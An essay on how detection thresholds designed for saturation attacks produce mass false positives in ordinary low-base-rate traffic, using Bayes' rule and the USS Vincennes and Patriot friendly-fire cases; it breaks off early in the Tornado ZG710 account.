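# When systems designed for saturation attacks are deployed among civilians

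## How a threshold set for an attack behaves in ordinary traffic

A saturation attack sends more threats at once than a defence can examine one by one. The Royal Air Force used this method against German night defences in the Second World War. The Germans had divided the approaches into zones, and the controller of each zone could direct only two fighters at a time. That was enough while British bombers flew singly on separate routes. Bomber Command then sent its aircraft through the middle of a zone in a massed stream. Navies later feared that anti-ship missiles would be used in the same way. The tactic also has civilian counterparts, such as thousands of forged benefit claims filed in a week, or more automated messages than any team of moderators can read.

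People who build defences against saturation attacks tend to build for speed, because a threat can get through while it waits in a queue. They automate the decision because no crew can keep up, and they write broad criteria because attackers vary the look of what they send. When the evidence is unclear, they would rather strike something harmless than let a threat pass, because each missile left alone raises the chance of a hit. If each missile has an even chance of getting through, at least one from a salvo of three will hit the target seven times in eight.

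These features work against the public the system is meant to defend when nearly everything that arrives is harmless. A system built for speed skips the second check that would clear a harmless item, even when there is time for one. Automation can apply a bad rule to thousands of people before anyone notices. Broad criteria flag unusual but harmless items, and there are many of these in ordinary traffic because its volume is so large. The preference for false alarms, which wastes an interceptor during a missile attack, can destroy an airliner in ordinary traffic.

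"Civilians" here includes airline passengers, people claiming benefits, and ordinary users of banks, social media and AI systems. One case concerns friendly military aircraft, which are harmless traffic for a defence built to shoot down enemies.

### Base rate, threshold and precision

Benign traffic is the harmless aircraft, claims, payments, posts or requests that reach a system. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is a real threat. A prior is the base rate that a designer or operator assumes before looking at a particular item, and it may be badly wrong.

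A classifier is a program or rule set that sorts items into classes such as threat and harmless. Most classifiers score each item, and the threshold is the score, or the set of criteria, at which the system treats an item as a threat. A false positive is a harmless item treated as a threat, and a miss is a real threat treated as harmless.

People constantly confuse two percentages. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system treats as threats. Precision is the share of items treated as threats that really are threats. A false-positive rate of 1% sounds as if 99 alarms in 100 were genuine, but it implies nothing of the sort until one knows the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

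precision = (base rate × share of threats caught) ÷ [(base rate × share of threats caught) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

When threats are rare, the last term swamps the others.

Precision alone does not settle where the threshold should go, because a miss and a false positive can differ enormously in cost. For a given item, acting makes sense when the probability that it is a threat, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the cost of a false positive. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a test on the evidence. Act when

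likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) ÷ P(threat)] × [cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the observed score is for a threat than for a harmless item. The two probabilities on the right are priors. The rule is part of signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. It also gives a fuller version that includes the benefits of correct decisions.

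In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) expressed the same idea for machine learning as a probability cut-off. If correct decisions cost nothing, a system should act once the probability of a threat exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a miss. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false positive, the cut-off is 1 in 101. In Elkan's example, a bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

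### One detector in two settings

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless items follow N(0,1), a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for threats follow N(3,1), the same curve centred on 3. The curves overlap, so errors are unavoidable. A gap of three standard deviations is optimistic. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns (2022) put the gap for commonly used diagnostic tests between 1 and 2, and observe that researchers rarely report 3 or more.

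If threats and harmless items arrive in equal numbers during an attack, and a false alarm does as much harm as a missed threat, the right-hand side of the decision rule is 1. The best threshold is then 1.5, halfway between the curves. At that threshold, the system flags 6.7% of harmless items and misses 6.7% of threats.

If the same system is moved, unchanged, to a place where 4,000 harmless items arrive for each threat (roughly the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles over Iraq in 2003), it still flags 6.7% of the harmless items. It therefore strikes about 267 of them for each threat that arrives, and its precision falls from 93% under attack to about 0.35%.

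The obvious fix is to reset the threshold. For bell curves of equal width, Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* shows that the best threshold can be found by dividing the natural logarithm of the rule's right-hand side by the gap between the curves, then adding half the gap. In this example, each tenfold change in the odds, or in how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, moves the threshold by about 0.77. At the true odds, if the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is about 4.26. False positives nearly vanish, but the system catches only about 10% of threats. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is about 2.73, which catches about 61% of threats and produces about 13 false positives for each threat.

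| Assumptions behind the threshold | Threshold | Threats caught | False-positive rate | False positives per threat at 4,000 to 1 | Precision at 4,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten threats per harmless item, equal costs | 0.73 | 99% | 23% | 928 | 0.11% |
| Even odds, equal costs | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 267 | 0.35% |
| True odds, a miss costs 100 times as much | 2.73 | 61% | 0.32% | 13 | 4.6% |
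| True odds, equal costs | 4.26 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.04 | 72% |

If a false positive and a missed threat each count as 1 unit of harm, switching the system off results in 1 unit for each threat that arrives, because every threat gets through. Running the system at its best threshold results in 0.94 units per threat, while leaving the threshold at 1.5 results in 267.

### A falling base rate and an inflated prior

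The number of false positives per threat rises from a handful to 267 without any change in the detector. Its false-positive rate stays at 6.7%, and only its precision falls. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect by testing one detector on three pools of data in which the thing to be detected made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of items. The detector's average precision was 95.5% on the first two pools. On the third it was 18.3%, about a fifth as high and close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule predicted from that pool's base rate.

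An inflated prior raises the false-positive rate itself, because somebody who expects an attack sets the threshold lower or reads the same evidence more suspiciously. If the designer in the example assumes ten threats for every harmless item, the best threshold on that assumption is 0.73. The system then flags 23% of harmless items instead of 6.7%, wherever it runs. In ordinary traffic, that produces 928 false positives per threat.

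False alarms can outnumber real ones because attacks are rare or because the detector flags a larger share of harmless traffic than it did in testing. The two causes often occur together, but measuring the false-positive rate on harmless traffic helps to tell them apart. If the rate matches the one found in testing, the detector is working as designed and the problem is the low base rate of attacks. A higher rate suggests that the threshold was lowered or that the harmless traffic differs from the test material.

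HIV blood tests are a documented case of a threshold that nobody reset. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, and across groups in which the estimated number of infected people ranged from 30 per 100,000, among low-risk blood donors, to 45,000 per 100,000, among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each type of error is held constant, the likelihood ratio that the rule requires falls from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

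The problem arose in computer security in the 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to two intrusions. If every ten records form one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine. Confirming a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 takes a very large number of tests. Several of the detectors Axelsson compared had rates ten to a thousand times higher than this, although the best came close to it. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions.

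Researchers often summarise a detector's accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen harmless item. This measure ignores the base rate, so it can look excellent even when most alerts are false. The detector in the worked example has an area of 0.98, but at a threshold of 1.5 it produces 267 false positives per threat. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a real instance, from detectors that watch AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) for signs that an attacker has taken control. One of these detectors had an area of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

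A detector's precision changes with the base rate, but a ranking of detectors can hold if it is based on the ratio of the share of bad items caught to the false-positive rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models as checkers of academic citations, found that with 2% of entries bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false. The ranking of the tools by precision would hold at any base rate, because their precision at a given base rate depends only on that ratio. Rankings based on other measures can reverse. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-generated images, an ensemble had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. With 1% of images synthetic, the ensemble's precision would be 13% and the single detector's 57%, the reverse of their order in the main comparison.

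There can be a sound reason for setting such a threshold. A designer who doesn't know the base rate can choose the threshold that does best under the least favourable one, an approach statisticians call min-max. In the worked example that weights both kinds of error equally, the least favourable base rate is 50% and the min-max threshold is 1.5. This threshold guarantees that the system gets no more than 6.7% of items wrong, whatever the mix of traffic. That guarantee is useful against an enemy who controls the mix, but it is of little use in a place with one threat per 4,000 harmless items, where a system that never acted would get only 0.025% of items wrong.

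### Correcting a classifier for a changed base rate

Operators who do know the new base rate need not build a new classifier. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction for a classifier that reports probabilities: multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescale so that the results sum to one. With two classes this amounts to

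new odds of a threat = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

Elkan proved an equivalent formula independently of how the classifier learned its probabilities.

An item that scores exactly 3, the average for a threat, is 90 times more likely to come from a threat than from a harmless source. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each therefore gives it a 98.9% probability of being a threat. When there is one threat per 4,000 harmless items, the corrected probability is 2.2%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but an operator shown 98.9% will probably act very differently from one shown 2.2%.

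Often nobody knows the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled new data. Their procedure starts with the old prior, corrects every output, takes the average of the corrected outputs as the new prior, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of diabetic and non-diabetic patients and tested it on data where only 20% belonged to the rarer class. The procedure estimated that share at 24.8% and raised correct classifications from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% using the true prior. The correction is useful at a base rate of 20%, but at 1 in 4,000 an error of a few percentage points would be more than a hundred times the base rate. For rare threats, operators therefore need an outside estimate, from investigated cases or random audits.

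The correction also assumes that harmless items look the same in both settings and merely become more numerous. A move from battlefield to ordinary life is likely to break that assumption. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that such methods may fail when the data within each class change as well. In the study of hijacked agents, one detector's precision at the same 2% base rate was 11.7% against plainly benign runs and 3.9% against "hard" harmless ones, the kind that the detectors flagged more often. In the worked example, if the harmless scores in the new setting centre on 0.5 instead of 0, the reset threshold of 2.73 gives about 52 false positives per threat instead of 13.

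### When a single miss can be catastrophic

There is a serious argument for keeping the attack threshold in ordinary traffic. One missile can sink a ship, and one bomb in a suitcase can destroy an airliner, while an unnecessary search delays a passenger by a few minutes. Years without an attack are also weak evidence that none is coming, because the enemy chooses when to strike. An enemy who learns that the defenders relax in ordinary traffic will see it as the best place to hide.

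Landy describes how the payoffs push an airport baggage screener toward a lenient (low) threshold, while the rarity of bombs pushes toward a strict one. The decision rule weighs the two using the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. At 4,000 harmless items per threat, the attack setting of 1.5 is exactly right if a miss is 4,000 times as bad as a false positive. That is easy to believe for a bag search, and the lenient setting is then correct, however low its precision.

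It is very hard to believe that a miss does far more harm than a false positive when the system responds by launching a missile. If the flagged aircraft may be an airliner, a false positive can kill as many people as a miss, and the ratio of the two harms drops to near 1. What the system does to the items it flags matters as much as what the threat could do. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical defence against fraudulent calls. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless calls has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of calls are attacks, and 8.3% when 0.1% are. The lower figure might be tolerable if the interruption is a callback before a large transfer, but much less so if the system blocks routine calls.

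At the attack setting, a threshold of 1.5, the example system produces 267 false positives and stops 0.93 of a threat. Switching the system off does less harm unless a miss is at least 286 times as harmful as a false positive.

The cost term is open to abuse mainly because nobody has to write it down. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their threshold, or unaware that they have one. Scurich and colleagues find the same in aviation security, where current practice rests on unstated assumptions about which trade-off is tolerable, and the people affected might not accept them. They call the choice of trade-off a value judgement. That seems right, and it is a reason to require someone to state the choice. When no one does, each operator chooses their own trade-off.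 Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks in the same 149 metal specimens. Their false-positive rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

If no one states how bad a miss is, it can be treated as infinitely bad. The rule then puts the threshold below every possible score, so the system should act against everything it encounters and the detector serves no purpose. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has accepted that a miss is only finitely bad, and it is fair to ask them for a number.

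A subtler error is to count caution twice. A designer may assume even odds "to be safe", though the true odds are 4,000 to 1 against a threat, and then also weight a miss 100 times as heavily as a false positive. Each step looks prudent, but together they put the threshold just below zero, where the system flags slightly more than half of all harmless items. Caution about consequences should affect only the weights, and the prior should be the best available estimate of how common threats are.

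Costs can also be miscounted, as Elkan shows with a table of loan decisions that researchers published with a widely used dataset. The table charged the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, though either refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of cash, because the compilers had measured the entries from different starting points. Security agencies face a similar temptation to miscount whenever the harm from a false positive falls on somebody outside the agency and so never appears in its accounts.

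Even a defender who cares only about missed attacks has reason to care about precision, because a threshold low enough to catch every attack can produce so many false alarms that nobody responds to a real one. Axelsson took studies of operators in power stations and other plants to suggest that most people lose faith in an alarm once half of its warnings are false, and that a "civilian" organisation would probably ignore such a system altogether. Security people have long known that the best time for an intruder to tackle an alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it.

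### Why better evidence matters more than a better threshold

Moving the threshold reduces either missed threats or false positives and increases the other. At 4,000 harmless items per threat, no setting in the table both catches most threats and keeps false positives below the number of threats. A detector with a gap of 2 between its curves, at the upper end of the ordinary range, does even worse. If a miss counts as much as 100 false positives, its best threshold catches only 20% of threats and gives about nine false positives per threat present.

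The trade-off between misses and false positives improves only when the two sets of scores move further apart. Suppose the system in the worked example takes a second, independent reading of every item, as accurate as the first, and averages the two. The gap grows from 3 standard deviations to 4.24. If a miss is still counted as 100 times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold now catches 89% of threats, up from 61%, and false positives drop from 13 per threat to fewer than 6. Four independent readings would catch 95% of threats with about one false positive for every 42 threats, even if the two errors were counted as equally bad.

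These gains require the checks to be independent. A second sensor that shares a fault with the first adds little, as does a reviewer who sees only the first system's verdict. One confirming test is also not always enough. Swets and colleagues cite estimates for a company that screens its employees for HIV, about 3 in 1,000 of whom are infected. Employees who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had a 13% probability of infection, so about six of every seven people who got the diagnosis did not have the virus.

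Air-defence crews can get further evidence from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which an aircraft answers a query with a code. Banks can run a step-up check, an extra test such as a request for a code, before refusing a suspicious transaction. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. These methods take from seconds to days, which defenders may not have in a saturation attack but usually have in ordinary traffic. Operators who keep both the speed and the threshold set for an attack give up the evidence that would have separated the rare threat from the 4,000 harmless items around it.

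## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and missiles that the US Navy had built to protect its fleets from massed Soviet attacks in the open ocean. Few airliners cross such a battlefield, and an unknown aircraft flying straight at a ship there is probably hostile. Aegis worked well that morning. It recorded the aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route, but several of the crew believed that a fighter was diving towards them.

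Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, with endorsements by General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three supported the captain's decision to fire, but they disagreed about which mistakes had mattered.

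### An open-ocean system under an air route

The United States sent Vincennes to the Gulf because Iran was building launch sites for Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the Strait. Iran and Iraq were at war and both attacking merchant ships, and American warships were escorting tankers. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, reports in *The Fog of War* that the Secretary of Defense approved the deployment over the objection of the Navy's top admiral. No cruiser of this kind had operated in such confined waters before.

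Eighteen airline routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable water. In one week that July, the air traffic centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights. Bandar Abbas airport, on the Iranian shore, served both airliners and fighters. When Flight 655 took off from there, Vincennes was only 47 nautical miles away, manoeuvring near the middle of the route the flight would follow.

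The crew had trained hard, but mostly for a different problem. In one exercise off the Philippines, they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic. They relied mainly on Mode IV, an encrypted IFF reply sent by friendly military aircraft. This method cannot distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter, because neither sends Mode IV. Fogarty concluded that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

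### How the attack on USS Stark raised the prior

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes how the crew lost their chance to react. When the jet was 43 miles away, a radar operator asked permission to warn it, but a superior said to wait in case it turned. The jet fired its first missile at 22.5 miles, and Stark's crew did not send their first warning until it was about 12 miles away.

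The Navy then revised its rules of engagement. Captains, in Crowe's words, "do not have to be shot at before responding". Under the decision rule, an event like the Stark attack can reasonably raise both the prior and the weight given to a miss. There were also newer reasons for concern. During a battle on 18 April 1988, eleven Iranian F-4 jets took off from Bandar Abbas, and an American ship fired on one that ignored warnings. Iran moved F-14 fighters to the airport in late June and flew a daily patrol with them from 25 June to 2 July. American intelligence warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

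Other evidence suggested that an attack by an Iranian fighter was less likely. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and their last confirmed strike had been five months earlier. Cox adds that the Navy had no intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with missiles for use against ships, although analysts thought it possible.

The crews' own experience may also have misled them. Between 2 June and 2 July, American ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Airliners were by far the more common aircraft in the area, but anyone judging from those figures would have thought them rare, because the figures counted only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge. Not all of the 125 military aircraft were attackers, either. On 8 June, in one of the few challenges to an airliner, USS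 Halyburton instructed a British Airways pilot landing at Dubai to turn. The pilot obeyed and almost collided with another civil aircraft.

A standing order built the inflated prior into procedure by requiring crews to label every aircraft that took off from Iran, including airliners leaving Bandar Abbas, "unknown assumed enemy". A captain still had to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile, unless it showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. However, supplementary guidance from 1986 warned that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment, so a crew that took this literally could never count normal behaviour as evidence that an aircraft was harmless.

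### Seven minutes in the air

Times here are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Iranian clocks were three and a half hours ahead of UTC, and clocks in Dubai were four hours ahead. The times in Cox's account are three hours ahead of UTC.

At 06:15 a helicopter crew from Vincennes reported gunfire from small Iranian Revolutionary Guard boats. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats, crossed into Iranian waters and opened fire at 06:43.

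Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. An operator on Vincennes followed the standing order and labelled the aircraft an assumed enemy. The Airbus transmitted code 6760 in Mode III, the IFF mode that civil aircraft use, until the missiles struck. Military aircraft can use Mode III too, so the code alone could not prove that the aircraft was civil.

At about 06:48 the ship's identification supervisor checked the airline schedule and overlooked the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the darkness of the combat information centre, the time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. In the same minute, the aircraft's track number changed. Vincennes's system had labelled it 4474, but the frigate USS Sides was sharing its own radar data under 4131. The computers correctly matched the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131.

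Radio warnings began at 06:49. About a minute later the supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The IFF equipment picked up replies from a set distance, and the supervisor had left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Word of an F-14 spread over the internal circuits, and someone typed "F-14" beside the contact on a large shared screen. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing on reports about aircraft, queried the contact again and got only Mode III, but continued to treat it as an F-14.

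At 06:51 the crew told the regional commander that they intended to fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander, who had no usable live data to check their report, agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. One officer on Vincennes jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, William Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgment. A round had jammed in the forward gun, and a full-rudder turn to bring the other gun to bear threw books and equipment across the room.

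The aircraft passed the 20-mile mark at 06:52, and Rogers held fire. From about 06:53:45, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Six seconds later, the pilot of Flight 655 signed off to Bandar Abbas with "thank you, good day". Two missiles hit the aircraft at 06:54:43, at 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship, well inside the flight's 20-mile-wide corridor. The dead included 65 children and infants.

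### The descent that never happened

The ship's recordings differ oddly from what several of the crew remembered. The figures here come from Fogarty's timeline.

| Distance from Vincennes (nautical miles) | Altitude the ship recorded (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

The recorded data show the aircraft climbing, although it was remembered as descending. Fogarty's medical advisers proposed "scenario fulfillment": once the coordinator was convinced that the contact was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. Crist found this the most reasonable explanation, since the coordinator's own screen would have shown steadily increasing altitude. However, the advisers reached Bahrain only after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty also offered simpler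 possibilities. The coordinator might have confused range with altitude on his screen, or called out falling ranges that listeners took for altitudes. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet, the remembered altitude, about 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

Another explanation, from Rogers, is that the crew confused the Airbus with a different aircraft. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester shared data on a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away under the number 4474, which the Airbus had carried three minutes earlier. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of an American jet approaching its carrier. Dotterway compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections, interviewed Rogers, and concluded that the evidence supported this account. On that view, the confusion between the two aircraft mattered more than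 stress.

Fogarty found that no track "crossover" had occurred, but this rules out only two aircraft sharing a number at the same moment, and someone could still have used the old number, 4474. His timeline shows that an operator on Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when its speed was 448 knots. The crew later reported that the aircraft they shot down had been flying at 445 knots, although the Airbus was doing about 380. Stress alone does not easily explain that match. But 4474 was gone from the ship's system by about 06:53:40, just before the reports of descent that Fogarty thought influenced the decision. A mix-up may have started the belief in a dive, but it cannot explain the later reports unless people were repeating what they had already heard. The recordings cannot settle the matter because they do not show what Rogers and his closest advisers did at their own consoles.

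### Warnings that an airliner could not answer

Rogers took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility. By the American count, Vincennes and Sides issued eleven warnings. Seven went out on a military distress frequency that the Airbus had no equipment to receive, and arriving ships had been briefed that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. The other four went out on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening to it. The warnings also gave a course, speed and altitude without making clear which aircraft they were meant for.

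A fighter on an attack run would have ignored these calls, and an airliner would very probably have missed them, so silence should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of which it was. The ships could have called air traffic control instead, but each had only one suitable radio, which was set to the distress frequency and could take more than an hour to retune.

The aircraft's position also misled Rogers. The aircraft was a little over 3 miles from the centre of a 20-mile corridor, and he had seen airliners keep exactly to the centre. The large screen showed the route as a single line, which made a normal position look like a deviation.

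### Why USS Sides stayed silent

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, was about 18 miles from Vincennes and watched the same contact. He had heard it reported as an F-14. He had the aircraft warned by radio, and his crew aimed a missile-guidance radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react. The aircraft did not react, kept climbing, and gave off no fighter radar signals. Carlson also considered its course relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. He decided that it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

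Carlson did not tell Vincennes because, Cox explains, he assumed the Aegis crew had a better picture than he did. The assumption was natural, but it left Vincennes without an independent second reading of the contact. Two of Carlson's crew had also recognised a regular civil flight, and one recalled telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it.

Carlson's job was easier than Rogers's because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Even so, his judgement shows that a crew with less advanced equipment could identify the flight correctly in the time available.

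### How much the mistakes mattered

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's command system. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed with both. He thought that without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought a correct altitude would probably not have changed the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack.

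If Crowe was right, any airliner that left Bandar Abbas during a gunfight, flew towards the ship and failed to answer was likely to be shot down, even if the ship's crew read every instrument correctly. This would make the case a very strong example of applying a threshold set for war to civil traffic. But Rogers's conduct suggests that he was still open to evidence. At 20 miles, he had permission to fire on a supposed F-14 and an adviser urging him to do so, but he waited because he had no electronic signals to confirm the identification. A clear report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait longer.

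A mistake in either direction could have killed hundreds of people, so the two errors were about equally serious. As a rough test, suppose that one in ten aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas in such conditions was an attacker, which is generous to the captain. Under the decision rule, the evidence then had to be at least nine times more likely from an attacker than from an airliner. The reports of a Mode II reply and a dive could have met that standard, but both were false. An aircraft that did not answer radio calls but was climbing in a civil corridor and transmitting a civil code is much weaker evidence than that. The high prior made the crew ready to fire, but they still needed the evidence that the misreadings supplied.

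### Where the fault lay

Aegis did not choose the target or fire on its own, and its sensors were accurate. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. He also argued that it lost much of its advantage in warning time near an airfield because of geography. This is fair to the engineers, but the geography was known before the ship sailed. Crowe defended the deployment because Aegis was the best available protection against Silkworm missiles. He may well be right, but that gave commanders more reason to work out in advance how the crew would recognise an airliner. Instead, the ship arrived with an order to presume every flight from Iran hostile.

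The ship's equipment made the crew's difficult task harder. The large screens could not show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a number on a small display and could not see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The IFF equipment did not automatically follow a selected aircraft. In the last minutes, one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar because a colleague had not completed the authorisation. But the equipment does not explain everything. Crist noted that Rogers's principal air-defence adviser could have disproved the supposed dive by looking at the screen in front of him.

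Rogers's decision to pursue the boats is harder to defend than his decision to fire on the aircraft. Cox says that Rogers broke standing orders by entering Iranian waters, and that the regional commander did not know the ship was there when he allowed it to fire on the boats. Fogarty recorded that the rules permitted ships to pursue attackers who remained a threat, and that the squadron commander had sent Vincennes north earlier that morning. The pursuit nevertheless put the ship in a gunfight under an air route, and Rogers had less than four minutes between first learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Some other captains in the area believed that he had caused the emergency himself.

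The largest share of the blame seems to belong to the commanders who sent the ship with that order and without a workable way to rule out airliners. They made those decisions before the stress and the jammed gun, and they had weeks to correct them. Crist directed a correction to the order after the shootdown. Fogarty found no negligence by any American involved. An unclassified release of the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that Crist had censured one officer, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit.

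Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF equipment follow a selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations in August 1988 and sent them to the Navy for action. Fogarty also proposed missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones would imitate airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire.

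### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In its 1990 written pleading, Iran called the shootdown an international crime and accused the United States of violating aviation treaties, a treaty between the two countries and the ban on the use of force. It rejected accident and self-defence as excuses, denied that the Navy had any right to challenge civil aircraft, and asked for compensation.

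Iran's argument that nobody could have misread such simple displays is unconvincing, because many of the crew remembered false altitudes. Its argument about the schedule is stronger. Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave Bandar Abbas across the Gulf early that morning, and it had not yet passed. A crew looking for a reason to hold fire could have expected it at any moment. Iran also inferred from the details in Fogarty's report that American forces had been listening to the flight's conversations with air traffic control. Investigators had this information weeks later, but that does not prove that Rogers had it during those seven minutes.

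The Court never ruled on the case. In February 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

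## Friendly aircraft taken for missiles: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British aircraft that the system's computer had labelled as an enemy missile, killing both people on board. The crew had read its screen correctly, unlike the crew of Vincennes, who misread equipment that was working properly. Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, also shot down an American fighter later in the campaign. It did very well against real missiles, which makes its record harder to judge than if it had simply malfunctioned.

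### How Patriot classified a track

The Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but after the 1991 Gulf War used it mainly against ballistic missiles. In 2003 this was its only assigned task, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent Pentagon advisory committee. Patriot crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

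Patriot's computer follows each object on the radar as a "track". In 2003 it compared each track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for hostile missiles and treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of hostility. If a track met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the matching symbol appeared on the crew's screen, and the crew had to decide whether to launch. The Defense Science Board called this operating protocol largely automatic and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

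The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for a system like this. The automation had built up gradually. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes how developers added more of it as threats became more sophisticated, until the operators were mostly supervising a computer instead of controlling a weapon by hand. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

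### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of Royal Air Force jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23:48 UTC on 22 March 2003 (02:48 local time), it had just begun to descend and was at about 17,900 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the conclusions of the RAF's board of inquiry.

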